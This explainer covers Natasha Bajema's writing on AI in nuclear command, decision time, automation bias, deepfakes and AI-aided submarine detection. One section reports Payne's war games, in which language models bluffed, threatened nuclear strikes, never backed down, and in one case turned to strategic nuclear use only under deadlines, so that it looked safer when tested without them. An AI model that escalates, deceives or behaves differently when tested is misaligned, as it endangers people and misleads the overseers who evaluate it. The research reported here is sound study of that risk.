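# Natasha Bajema on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

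## Who is Natasha Bajema, and where could AI enter the control of nuclear weapons?

Natasha Bajema is an American specialist in nuclear and biological weapons who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the risk of nuclear war. Her subject is the use of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software works out its own rules from data, in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, communication links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Nuclear-armed states have relied on computers in NC3 since the Cold War, and recent advances have increased their interest in adding machine learning. Specialists disagree about whether it would give leaders better information in a crisis or rush them into mistakes. Bajema takes the risk of rushed mistakes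 seriously and wants people to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Career and writings

Bajema works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research center in Monterey, California. According to the center, she holds a doctorate in international relations from Tufts University and spent more than a decade on nuclear policy and emerging technology inside the US government. She was a senior research fellow at the National Defense University, which educates officers and officials for the Pentagon. She also served as a special advisor at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US warheads, and in the Pentagon, on nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs.

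She left Washington in 2019. Calvin University, her old college, profiled her in *On a Nuclear Trail* (2022). By then she was spending her savings on a tour of nuclear weapons sites, which she filmed to educate the public. She was also directing the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research organization, where she led projects on emerging technologies and nuclear decision-making. She then joined the Martin Center. This history helps to explain why she writes magazine articles and fiction as well as papers for officials. She approaches AI as a policy analyst, and her main study of it draws heavily on interviews and surveys of technical specialists.

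Her dated writings on AI and nuclear risk, with the earlier work that led to them, are these:

- May 2017: *Peril and Promise*, a National Defense University publication on how emerging technologies could increase the threat from weapons of mass destruction.
- April 2018: *Emergence and Convergence*, a risk survey and paper series from the same university that dealt with 3D printing, robotics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.
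- 2022: "AI's 6 Worst-Case Scenarios", a magazine article on ways in which AI could do serious harm.
- 2022: "Will AI Steal Submarines' Stealth?", a magazine article on the detection of submarines.
- 2024: *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a primer that urges diplomats and policymakers to learn how AI works.
- September 2025: Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, assessed how AI affects the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

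The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists two more works without dates. *Rescind Order* is a thriller about AI and nuclear war. The other, listed in the center's *Natasha Bajema Articles*, is a *Foreign Policy* piece on whether the AUKUS submarine deal between Australia, Britain and the United States makes sense as the oceans become more transparent.

### Building weapons and using them

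These works address whether AI helps a state or a terrorist group to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and, separately, whether it makes states more likely to use the nuclear weapons they already have. We can infer very little about one question from the answer to the other. For example, a technology that is useless to a terrorist seeking plutonium could still mislead a president during a missile alert.

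Bajema examined the first question with Mara Zarka of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the research through a contract with Middlebury College. Bajema and Zarka present the views in the paper as their own. They released it on 29 January 2026, four months after the date on its cover.

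The study was a year-long structured consultation. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions, and finally held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry worked through near-term scenarios. Most of the core nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 responses each, mostly from people in the United States and allied countries. The team gave priority to people who advise or support governments, reasoning that much of the literature is speculative and history offers few cases to study. The results are informed opinion from a fairly small group. The team did not test whether people with AI tools get further than people without them, but recommends that others run such assessments regularly.

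Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect on weapons development is evolutionary and not yet revolutionary. It speeds up work for those who already have money and expertise, and does much less for novices. They start by asking what problem AI would solve for a weapons program, a question they think others skip. Scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago by other means. Where gaps remain, the data needed to train a model are often secret or do not exist. Building a weapon also takes hands-on skill that nobody has fully written down. The largest obstacle to building nuclear weapons is obtaining weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, which AI cannot produce. Bajema and Zarka add that capability alone does not make a threat, since few non-state groups have moved from interest in such weapons to action, and those that do tend to prefer methods they know.

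The argument from nuclear material is the strongest of these, because it holds however good the software becomes. The argument from unreliable software has weakened since the experts made it. They were judging models available before September 2025, which often produced plausible falsehoods, and models have improved a great deal since then. Bajema and Zarka allowed for such progress, writing that the barriers could fall faster if AI could use robots capable of delicate physical work, or if general models came to match human knowledge in every field.

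The paper gives the second question less space, though the authors complain that others neglect it too. They think the focus on AI and biological weapons has drawn attention away from nuclear command. They say several nuclear-armed states are already testing or deploying AI there for tasks such as early warning and targeting, but they do not name the states.

### From detection to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed it for the Federation of American Scientists in *All the King's Weapons*, using public documents and interviews with former officials. The procedure for responding to an incoming missile attack has six steps.

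1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command in Nebraska and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.
2. Assessment. Early-warning teams judge how confident they are that the attack is real. They compare the satellite data with ground radar, which could pick up an intercontinental missile roughly 10 minutes after launch. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to deceive both.
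3. Conference. Officers bring more and more senior people into an emergency call, ending with the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president at once. The head of Strategic Command would then explain the prepared strike options.
4. Order. The president alone decides, and is free to wait. A president who wants to launch proves his identity with a code printed on a card, known as the "biscuit".
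5. Transmission. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It could do this and send the message within a minute.
6. Launch. Crews check the message against codes that they keep in a safe. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines could fire after about 15. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

Decision time is the interval between a warning and the last moment at which a leader can order a response. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast about half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. On a 30-minute flight, radar confirmation takes 10 minutes, transmitting the order takes one, and a land-based crew needs two to carry it out. That leaves at most 17 minutes to assemble the conference,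 brief the president and choose a response. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 of those minutes.

The deadline comes partly from physics and partly from policy. It applies only if a president wants to launch under attack, which means firing after the warning but before the attacking warheads land. Critics want to abandon that option because false alarms occurred several times during the Cold War, and a hasty response to one could have started a nuclear war. In a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, former defense secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina argue that American policy pushes presidents toward launching under attack. Defenders reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

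The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, carried out an independent study of the problem at Congress's request. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the ability to launch promptly while improving warning, preparation and the survivability of US forces. They also cautioned that bad decisions can come from false assumptions, groupthink and too much information as well as from too little time. Software that saves a president three minutes but adds more information to review might therefore not lead to a better decision.

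The pressure of the deadline depends on which of a state's forces would survive if it waited. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear attack. It usually relies on ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Chambers and colleagues reason that survivable forces make an immediate decision less urgent because a state loses less by riding out an attack. Similar reasoning underlies strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. A government that trusts its second strike can take time to check a warning again, rather than firing early for fear of losing its missiles on the ground.

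### Existing automation and the likely place of AI

Machines already do much of the work in these six steps. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes software that raises an alert when sensor readings cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. The American system requires at least two independent kinds of sensor to agree first. Other programs merge the raw data into a threat assessment, calculate where and when each missile will land, track the readiness of US forces and lay out options for commanders. Once a person has decided, software composes the launch message. People check the assessment, hold the conference, make the decision and turn the launch keys.

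Early-warning software has traditionally followed rules that engineers write in advance. For example, a rule might trigger an alert when a heat plume exceeds a certain brightness and matches a radar track. Anyone with access can later read the rule and see why the alarm went off. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have preferred such systems because their reasoning is transparent and predictable.

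In machine learning, as Bajema and Zarka describe it, programmers specify the output they want and supply large amounts of data instead of writing rules, and the model finds statistical patterns that connect the data to the output. This makes it possible to tackle problems that nobody understands well enough to write rules for. But the result depends on how well the data represent the conditions in which the model will work. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers of early-warning systems have no recordings of one. They would have to train models on test launches, simulations and peacetime data, and a real attack might resemble none of these.

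Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter mainly through warning and decision support, and secondarily through targeting. In warning, it could quickly combine data from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. In decision support, it could recommend courses of action within moments. In targeting, it could keep re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrives. Much of NC3 is secret, so part of their forecast is inference. For example, they predict AI in a new Navy data link, although the manufacturer's description does not mention AI.

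Other evidence is firmer. NORAD has a system called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can assess threats faster with it. They also quote Strategic Command, which promised Congress in 2025 to use AI to speed up human decisions and to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. China may be able to adopt AI more easily than the United States or Russia because, as Saltini and colleagues note, its command system is simpler and has no large stock of Cold War hardware to refit.

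AI would more immediately change what a president hears before giving the order, which is the fourth step. Neither primer predicts that a machine will take over the order itself. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the concern that AI in ordinary sensors and conventional weapons systems, well outside the recognized nuclear network, could give leaders false confidence in their picture of events. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also warned in a 2025 paper that pressure for faster reactions may increase miscalculation and error in decisions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Technical limits may slow these changes. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists unreliable output among the obstacles to adoption.

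Bajema and Zarka list improving early warning and reducing false alarms among the potential uses of AI, but they also warn that using it in command and control could increase the risk of escalation or miscalculation when information is uncertain. They recommend assessing those risks before going further and building international norms on human control, verification and stability in a crisis.

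## What does Bajema say automation and speed would do in a nuclear crisis?

Bajema argues that competition for speed could lead governments to hand military decisions to software they do not fully understand, and that an automated action could then start a nuclear war nobody intended. She makes this argument briefly in a magazine article. Her later, longer work on the flaws of AI systems is mostly about other uses, but much of it also applies to AI used for nuclear warning or launch advice.

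### The race for speed

Bajema (2022) made this argument in *AI's 6 Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2022. She used interviews with AI experts to describe dangers more ordinary than the film plot in which machines become conscious and turn on humanity. Most of these dangers could develop if nobody acts to stop them.

One of the six scenarios concerns national security. AI makes military systems faster, so the first countries to adopt it gain an advantage. Bajema writes that leaders may be tempted to delegate command-and-control decisions to machine-learning models and remove human oversight to gain speed. Even an automated launch of missile defenses, without human authorization, could then cause unintended escalation and lead to nuclear war.

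The machines in this example launch interceptors, not nuclear weapons. Because interceptors are defensive, a government might think it safe to automate them. But an adversary's officers would see rockets leaving the ground and have minutes to identify them. Even if they identified the interceptors correctly, they might take the launch as a sign of war, since a state planning to strike first would want its defenses ready for the retaliation. These intermediate steps are one possible reading of Bajema's example, and she does not give a probability for any of them.

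Two of the experts Bajema interviewed describe related dangers. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center, describes a single fault that cuts communications, causes panic and leads to a series of miscalculations. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI warns that major powers may cut corners on safety, testing or human oversight to be first, which he calls a "race to the bottom". Toner's scenario does not require such a race. Bajema herself draws the link from delegated command to nuclear war.

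Concern about speed is common among specialists. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cites Paul Scharre's warnings about algorithms that outpace human deliberation. He also cites James Johnson, who argued in 2023 that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling on which strategic stability depends.

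The most doubtful step in Bajema's argument is the claim that leaders would give up oversight. The claim is fairly plausible for missile defense, where a delay of seconds can mean a missed interception. It is less plausible for the decision to use nuclear weapons, where people spend most of the available time assessing the warning and deliberating. A government could save that time by removing people from the decision, but it would gain little if it had a secure second-strike capability.

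Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, develops this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Bajema also interviewed him for her article, but about domestic repression and biased design. Horowitz (2026) argues that states that doubt their second-strike capability are more likely than confident ones to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. He calls this judgment tentative because the technology is still young. If he is right, the temptation Bajema describes is strongest in states with small or vulnerable arsenals.

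Uncertainty about AI could also make governments more cautious, because leaders who cannot predict how a model would behave in a war have a reason to keep it away from their most dangerous weapons. But they may be just as uncertain about a rival's progress, and could assume the worst and rush their own systems into service.

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to intimidate others, even if it gained no useful time. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, presented British members of parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. The threat was hypothetical, though, and a real government would also have to accept the risk that its own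 system might fail.

### False information in a crisis

AI could also mislead the people who remain in charge. Another of the six scenarios involves deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video, audio or text that look or sound real. Bajema warns that they may someday lead national-security officials to act on false information and cause a major crisis or a war.

Bajema (2024) returns to this problem in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a primer for policymakers and diplomats. She uses the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 to show how disinformation might affect a nuclear crisis. US intelligence was already tracking the balloon when a photographer in Montana posted clear pictures of it. The pictures went viral, people reported many more sightings, and the Pentagon announced that it was tracking other suspicious objects, which turned out to be a mistake.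 Conspiracy theories drew attention away from reports that strong winds had blown the balloon off course. Under intense pressure to act, the Biden administration postponed the secretary of state's trip to China and shot the balloon down. The defense secretary then called his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the minister refused to take the call.

Bajema acknowledges that the damage to relations was temporary. Nothing in her account involves AI, and the photographs that started the uproar were genuine. The episode shows how publicity can limit leaders' choices and how a crisis line can fail when one side doesn't answer. It is weaker evidence about deepfakes. During a missile alert, a president would rely more on sensors and military officers than on social media. Fabricated material would probably have more influence in the days before, when it could affect what leaders expect an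 adversary to do.

The primer cites a 2022 handbook on nuclear decision-making and risk reduction that Bajema wrote with John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, for the Council on Strategic Risks. Fiction such as her thriller *Rescind Order* can help readers imagine a crisis, but it cannot show how likely one is, because the author decides how the machines and the people behave.

### Flaws in the software

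The 2024 primer explains several ways AI systems fail. Bajema applies them mainly to nonproliferation work, such as analyzing trade data or drafting policy documents. She comes closest to discussing nuclear command in a passage on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by using machine learning to find possible targets in drone video. According to Bajema, Maven now contributes to a decision-support system for conventional and nuclear operations. She does not explain how each type of failure would affect early warning or launch decisions, so this section goes beyond her text when it applies them to those tasks.

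Bajema distinguishes between predictive and generative AI. A predictive model performs one defined task, such as estimating the probability that an image contains a cat. A generative model produces new text, images or other content. Software that classifies a heat signature as a missile would be predictive, while software that summarizes intelligence for a president could be generative.

Generative models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound right. Bajema explains that a language model predicts the next words from patterns in its training data, with some randomness built in. It may therefore fill a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. Developers can reduce the randomness, but this tends to make the output less creative. In a nuclear crisis, a model might invent a troop movement in an otherwise accurate briefing. Bajema thought in 2024 that existing designs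 were unlikely to eliminate the problem, though she noted that newer models were much more accurate than earlier ones. Models have continued to improve, but an officer who has never caught a system making a mistake has less reason to check it.

Poor data would affect both kinds of AI. Bajema writes that an average algorithm with good data can outperform a better algorithm without it. A more capable model would not make up for the lack of data on real nuclear attacks. Developers could generate artificial data, but according to the primer, such data tend to overrepresent common cases. For example, a set of artificial dog pictures might include many golden retrievers and few rare breeds. In early warning, rare cases matter most, such as an unusual attack or a harmless event that looks like an attack.

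Complexity makes failures harder to foresee. Bajema borrows an example from Scharre, in which a software glitch in 2012 caused an automated system at Knight Capital, a trading firm, to make trades that lost $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm. The example shows how much damage fast automation can do before people intervene, although it does not show a danger specific to machine learning.

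Programmers can see the inputs and outputs of deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent AI, but often cannot explain the steps between. Bajema warns that this makes it hard for policymakers to understand or trust systems that support their decisions. She also reports promising research at the AI company Anthropic on interpreting how models reach their outputs. An explanation of a model's output would help during a missile alert only if it reached an officer within minutes and was simple enough to act on.

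An attacker could also cause errors deliberately. Bajema describes how changing a few pixels can make a model misidentify an object, and how malicious training data can alter a model's behavior. An adversary might use similar methods to hide a real missile or make a nonexistent one appear. The cross-check between satellites and radar would make this harder.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system can produce alarms that are nearly all false. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Bajema.

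Suppose a system screens 10,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack, producing an average of one false alarm a year. Suppose also that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, and that the system would always detect it. Over 1,000 years, the expected result is about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even though the system classifies at least 99.99% of events correctly.

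The result depends on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Assumptions | False alarms per year | Real attacks per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 1 | 0.001 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 0.1 | 0.001 | About 1 in 100 |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 11 |
| A second sensor confirms real attacks and rejects all but 1 in 1,000 false alarms | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 2 |

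The second sensor helps most, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. If engineers train the software for both sensors on the same simulations, both may misread the same unusual event. In the crisis case, leaders would have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

Operators might not reason this way under pressure. An officer who knows that a system is 99.99% accurate could easily conclude that an alarm is 99.99% likely to be real. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make this mistake more dangerous.

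Other settings provide evidence of such bias. *Strangelove redux* (2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses a study of pilots to illustrate how readily people trust automated systems. The pilots told researchers that they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without corroboration. In 2003, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defense system was involved in two fatal friendly-fire incidents, which the Stanley Center, an American policy organization, attributes to naive trust in the system and inadequate preparation of its operators. The center also finds excessive trust aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

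A nuclear warning system has more safeguards than an air defense battery, but the extra teams and officers who review an alarm help only if they check the evidence themselves. If each team assumes the previous one checked it, a single machine error could pass through all of them.

Horowitz expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This is plausible for systems that people use every day and whose mistakes they soon discover. But early-warning crews can practice only on simulated attacks. Long experience of false alarms might also lead them to distrust the system too much and dismiss a real warning.

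### Language models in simulated crises

Bajema suggested in her primer that groups of AI agents could be used to study crisis escalation. Payne ran an experiment of this kind in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

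The scenarios included disputes over resources, tests of an alliance, fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne also added random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended.

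The models readily escalated. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attack was rare but did occur. King's College London reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios (*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026), whereas Tech Newsday reported that a model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of games (*AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, 2026). These are very different outcomes, since governments can make nuclear threats without intending to carry them out.

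The results most relevant to Bajema's concern about speed come from the 12 games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with deadlines, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne observed that one model seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A developer who tested that model only without time limits could have judged it much safer than it was. However, the deadlines were part of the scenario, and the models still completed every stage of reasoning on each turn. The games therefore tested the pressure to act before it is too late, but not the effect of giving a decision-maker less time to think.

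The design of Payne's games may also have encouraged escalation. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports this objection from a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Payne's results give it some support, because every game had a winner and 86% ended in a knockout. Real leaders can often end a crisis with a compromise that neither side counts as a defeat. The sample was also small, and newer models may behave differently.

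The 21 games had no human players for comparison, and Payne cautions that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites Lamparth and colleagues, who in 2024 compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

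In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that nobody is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. His experiment shows what some models chose when they had full control of a fictional state. To learn how much a model's advice would influence a president, researchers would need to have people make the decision and compare their choices with and without that advice.

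## Could AI expose missile submarines, and would that weaken deterrence?

A government with missile submarines safely at sea does not have to respond immediately when its warning system indicates an attack. Bajema has written two magazine articles about whether AI could make those submarines vulnerable by making them easier to find. Detection will probably improve, but an enemy would need much more than that to disarm a large fleet.

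### The two articles

Bajema's "Will AI Steal Submarines' Stealth?" appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2022, and a technology blog reprinted its opening in *Will AI Remove Submarine Stealth* (2022). In that opening, she explains that mutually assured destruction depends on the second strike that hidden submarines provide, because each side must know that an attack would bring about its own ruin. She argues that a technology that made submarines trivially easy to spot could therefore undermine world peace.

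In 2022, Bajema cited a forecast from the Australian National University that submarines may lose the ability to hide as early as 2050 (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, *Transparent Oceans*, 2020). The date matters to her because navies spread the cost of a submarine over at least 60 years, so one that entered service in 2022 should still be at sea in 2082.

*Foreign Policy* and *IEEE Spectrum* jointly published her second article, *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth*, in 2024. It focuses on attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and do not carry ballistic missiles. Under the AUKUS deal, Australia will acquire three to five American Virginia-class boats at about $4.3 billion each. Bajema asks whether this is a good time to spend so much on stealth.

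By 2024 she was attributing the 2050 date to "some experts" and giving considerable space to others who are unconcerned. She describes a contest in which navies can fool or attack the new sensors. She concludes that the future of AUKUS may depend less on any loss of stealth than on practical problems, such as the cost of a base in Western Australia and a shrinking stock of uranium fuel. She also puts the working life of Australia's first boats at 33 years, which would leave them fewer years in service after 2050.

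### How navies search

Scott Minium, a former commander of an American submarine squadron, told Bajema that tracking a submarine takes two steps. The searcher detects a possible signature, such as a pattern of noise, and then compares it with known signatures to decide whether it comes from a submarine. Navies have several ways to pick up a signature:

- Passive sonar. Underwater microphones, or hydrophones, listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. The listener gives nothing away. But a modern submarine may make less noise than the waves, ships and animals around it.
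- Active sonar. A ship or buoy sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. This can find a silent submarine, but the pulse also reveals the searcher.
- Magnetic detection. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with roughly the cube of distance, so an instrument must become eight times as sensitive to double its range. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, examined sensors that use quantum effects to measure the field more precisely. Extra precision helps little where natural variation in the field already hides the submarine.
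- Wake detection. A moving submarine disturbs the water, and moving seawater produces faint magnetic signals of its own. China claims to have a system for tracking these signals, which the defense website 19FortyFive considers emerging and unproven.
- Satellites. Radar can look for patterns on the surface, and lidar can send laser pulses into the water and measure the reflections. According to Bradbury and colleagues, a Chinese laboratory hopes to find submarines as deep as 500 meters with lidar on satellites. Water absorbs and scatters light, which makes this very difficult.
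- Uncrewed vehicles. Small underwater drones can carry sensors to many places cheaply. Their batteries limit how long they can search, and they cannot easily report what they find because radio barely penetrates seawater.

Submarine machinery tends to produce steady tones, while much of the ocean's noise is irregular. A machine learning model trained on recordings can learn to recognize those tones when they are too weak for a human operator to notice. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have good sensors but must sort through more and messier data than people can manage.

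Software can also combine readings from different sensors. As in missile warning, this reduces false alarms as long as the sensors' errors are independent. A faint sound and a small magnetic disturbance could together justify sending an aircraft, even if neither would alone.

The gain in range from better processing is easy to overestimate. If sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so software that detects a signal four times weaker doubles the range. That would be a large improvement, but Bradbury and colleagues note that the acoustic detectability of Western submarines fell by "some orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) during the Cold War. The ocean may also become harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming will shorten the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

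Chinese researchers have published much bolder results, including an AI system that, DW reported, located its target in about 95% of computer simulations. Edward Black and Kaushal of RUSI, whose analysis Asia Times summarized, caution that such performance would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the targets' signatures. Navies closely guard the signatures of their missile submarines, so a rival may have few recordings to train a model on.

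### Countermeasures

Bajema describes how designers make submarines harder to detect. Rubber tiles on the hull absorb sonar, special materials damp vibration, and pump-jets leave less turbulence than ordinary propellers. Navies also wrap hulls in high-voltage cables to remove leftover magnetism. But Bryan Clark, a naval expert at the Hudson Institute, told her that physics and cost now limit how much quieter submarines can get.

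Navies could try to confuse the searcher instead. Minium suggests changing a submarine's sound, for example by making its active sonar resemble whale calls. A model that has learned certain signatures may misidentify a submarine whose signature has changed slightly. This would probably work only until the other side recorded the new sound and retrained its software. It would also help missile submarines less, since they avoid active sonar when hiding.

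Drones could help both sides. Clark points out that they can mask a submarine by making noise elsewhere. P. W. Singer of New America, a Washington think tank, proposes flooding an area with false signatures. Hunters who chased the decoys would expose themselves and might waste expensive weapons.

Navies could also attack the sensor network. Singer told Bajema that countries cannot afford to watch the whole ocean and will concentrate on choke points, which gives an opponent a few important targets. An opponent could disable these sensors with a cyberattack, or take them over and send false signals while they appear to work normally. It could also poison the data used to train the AI, though Clark thinks an attacker would probably need physical access or a way to insert bad data by radio. He also describes a ship's crew cutting seabed cables with the anchor and passing it off as an accident.

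Bajema presents these attacks as ways to protect submarines and does not discuss how an opponent might interpret them. In a crisis, a government whose undersea sensors suddenly failed might conclude that an attack was coming. Decoys and quieter hulls carry less of this risk.

### Why finding a submarine once is not enough

A detection is useful to an attacker only while the submarine stays near where the sensor found it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a submarine travels at 5 knots (5 nautical miles an hour) and its pursuer loses contact for 10 hours. The submarine could then be anywhere within 50 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 7,850 square nautical miles.

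The area grows with the square of the time. After 20 hours it is about 31,400 square nautical miles, four times as large as after 10 hours. If the submarine traveled at 10 knots, the area would grow to that size in 10 hours, though the submarine would make more noise.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 knots and can detect the submarine within 1 nautical mile on either side. It searches a strip 2 nautical miles wide, or 400 square nautical miles an hour. In the hour after the 10-hour gap, the circle grows by about 1,650 square nautical miles, so a single aircraft falls further behind the longer it searches. A coastline or a good guess about the submarine's course would reduce the area to search, and a longer-range sensor would let the aircraft search it faster.

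A pursuer does best to pick up a submarine outside its port and never lose contact. George Moore of the James Martin Center told Bajema that an AUKUS submarine would have to trail each Chinese missile submarine as it left port, before it went silent. He does not think the allies have enough boats to do this.

### From exposed submarines to an early launch

Bajema's warning about world peace depends on a chain of events, most of which she does not spell out. A fuller version might run as follows:

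1. An attacker's sensors detect the missile submarines, and its software identifies them correctly.
2. The attacker keeps track of all those at sea, or can find them again at a moment of its choosing.
3. It destroys them before any can fire.
4. The other government learns that this is possible, or fears that it is, and has few other weapons that would survive.
5. That government decides to launch on warning, or to strike first, instead of finding better ways to protect its forces.

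AI could help a lot with finding and identifying submarines, and somewhat with following them. Destroying them requires having weapons within reach of every submarine and attacking them all almost simultaneously, because the loss of one could alert the rest. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, points out in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* that it remains hard to track a deep target accurately and attack it.

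Even a high success rate against each submarine may not prevent retaliation. Suppose eight are at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so at least one would probably survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 98.7% chance against each. However, a breakthrough that worked against one submarine might also work against the others of its class. The outcomes would then not be independent, and destroying all eight would be more likely than this calculation suggests.

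Small fleets are much more exposed. A country that keeps one missile submarine on patrol, as Britain normally does, would lose its whole force at sea to one successful attack. Noise and geography also matter. Bajema reports that Chinese submarines are noisier than American ones and that China bases its missile submarines at one port, on Hainan Island. Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told her that AUKUS submarines could put China's missile submarines at risk. China might therefore face the pressure long before the United States, although Bajema expects newer Chinese submarines to be much quieter.

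Stefanick (2025) describes American missile submarines as the opposite case, with access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. An enemy would have to spend enormous sums hunting them without knowing whether it would succeed. Their security relies heavily on even the first steps of search and detection being impractical. If AI made those steps practical, the United States would lose an important layer of protection but still have others.

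Fear that submarines could be found could change a government's behavior before the threat was real. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* links exposed submarines to pre-emptive attack, weaker no-first-use pledges and a lower threshold for using nuclear weapons. A government that doubted its submarines could stay hidden would depend more on land-based missiles and have more reason to launch under attack. It could also build more submarines or mobile launchers, which would take longer but reduce the pressure to fire early. That buildup could start an arms race.

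### Two forecasts

Bradbury and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors will be able to detect large objects such as submarines. They did not estimate whether a navy could track and destroy a fleet.

The estimate came from a workshop in May 2019 and a program called Intelfuze, which intelligence analysts use when data are poor. The team chose ten factors, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and ways to avoid detection. Each possible outcome started at 50%. The team then judged how strongly one development would affect another. For example, they thought good enough underwater communication would make a dense network of drones 75% likely. They added opinions from 16 publications, and the program combined everything into a likelihood and a separate measure of certainty.

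| Assumptions | Chance of transparent oceans | Certainty |
|---|---:|---:|
| All factors included | 80% | 79% |
| Searcher has no geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in avoiding detection | 88% | 77% |
| No geographical advantage and no progress in avoiding detection | 83% | 65% |

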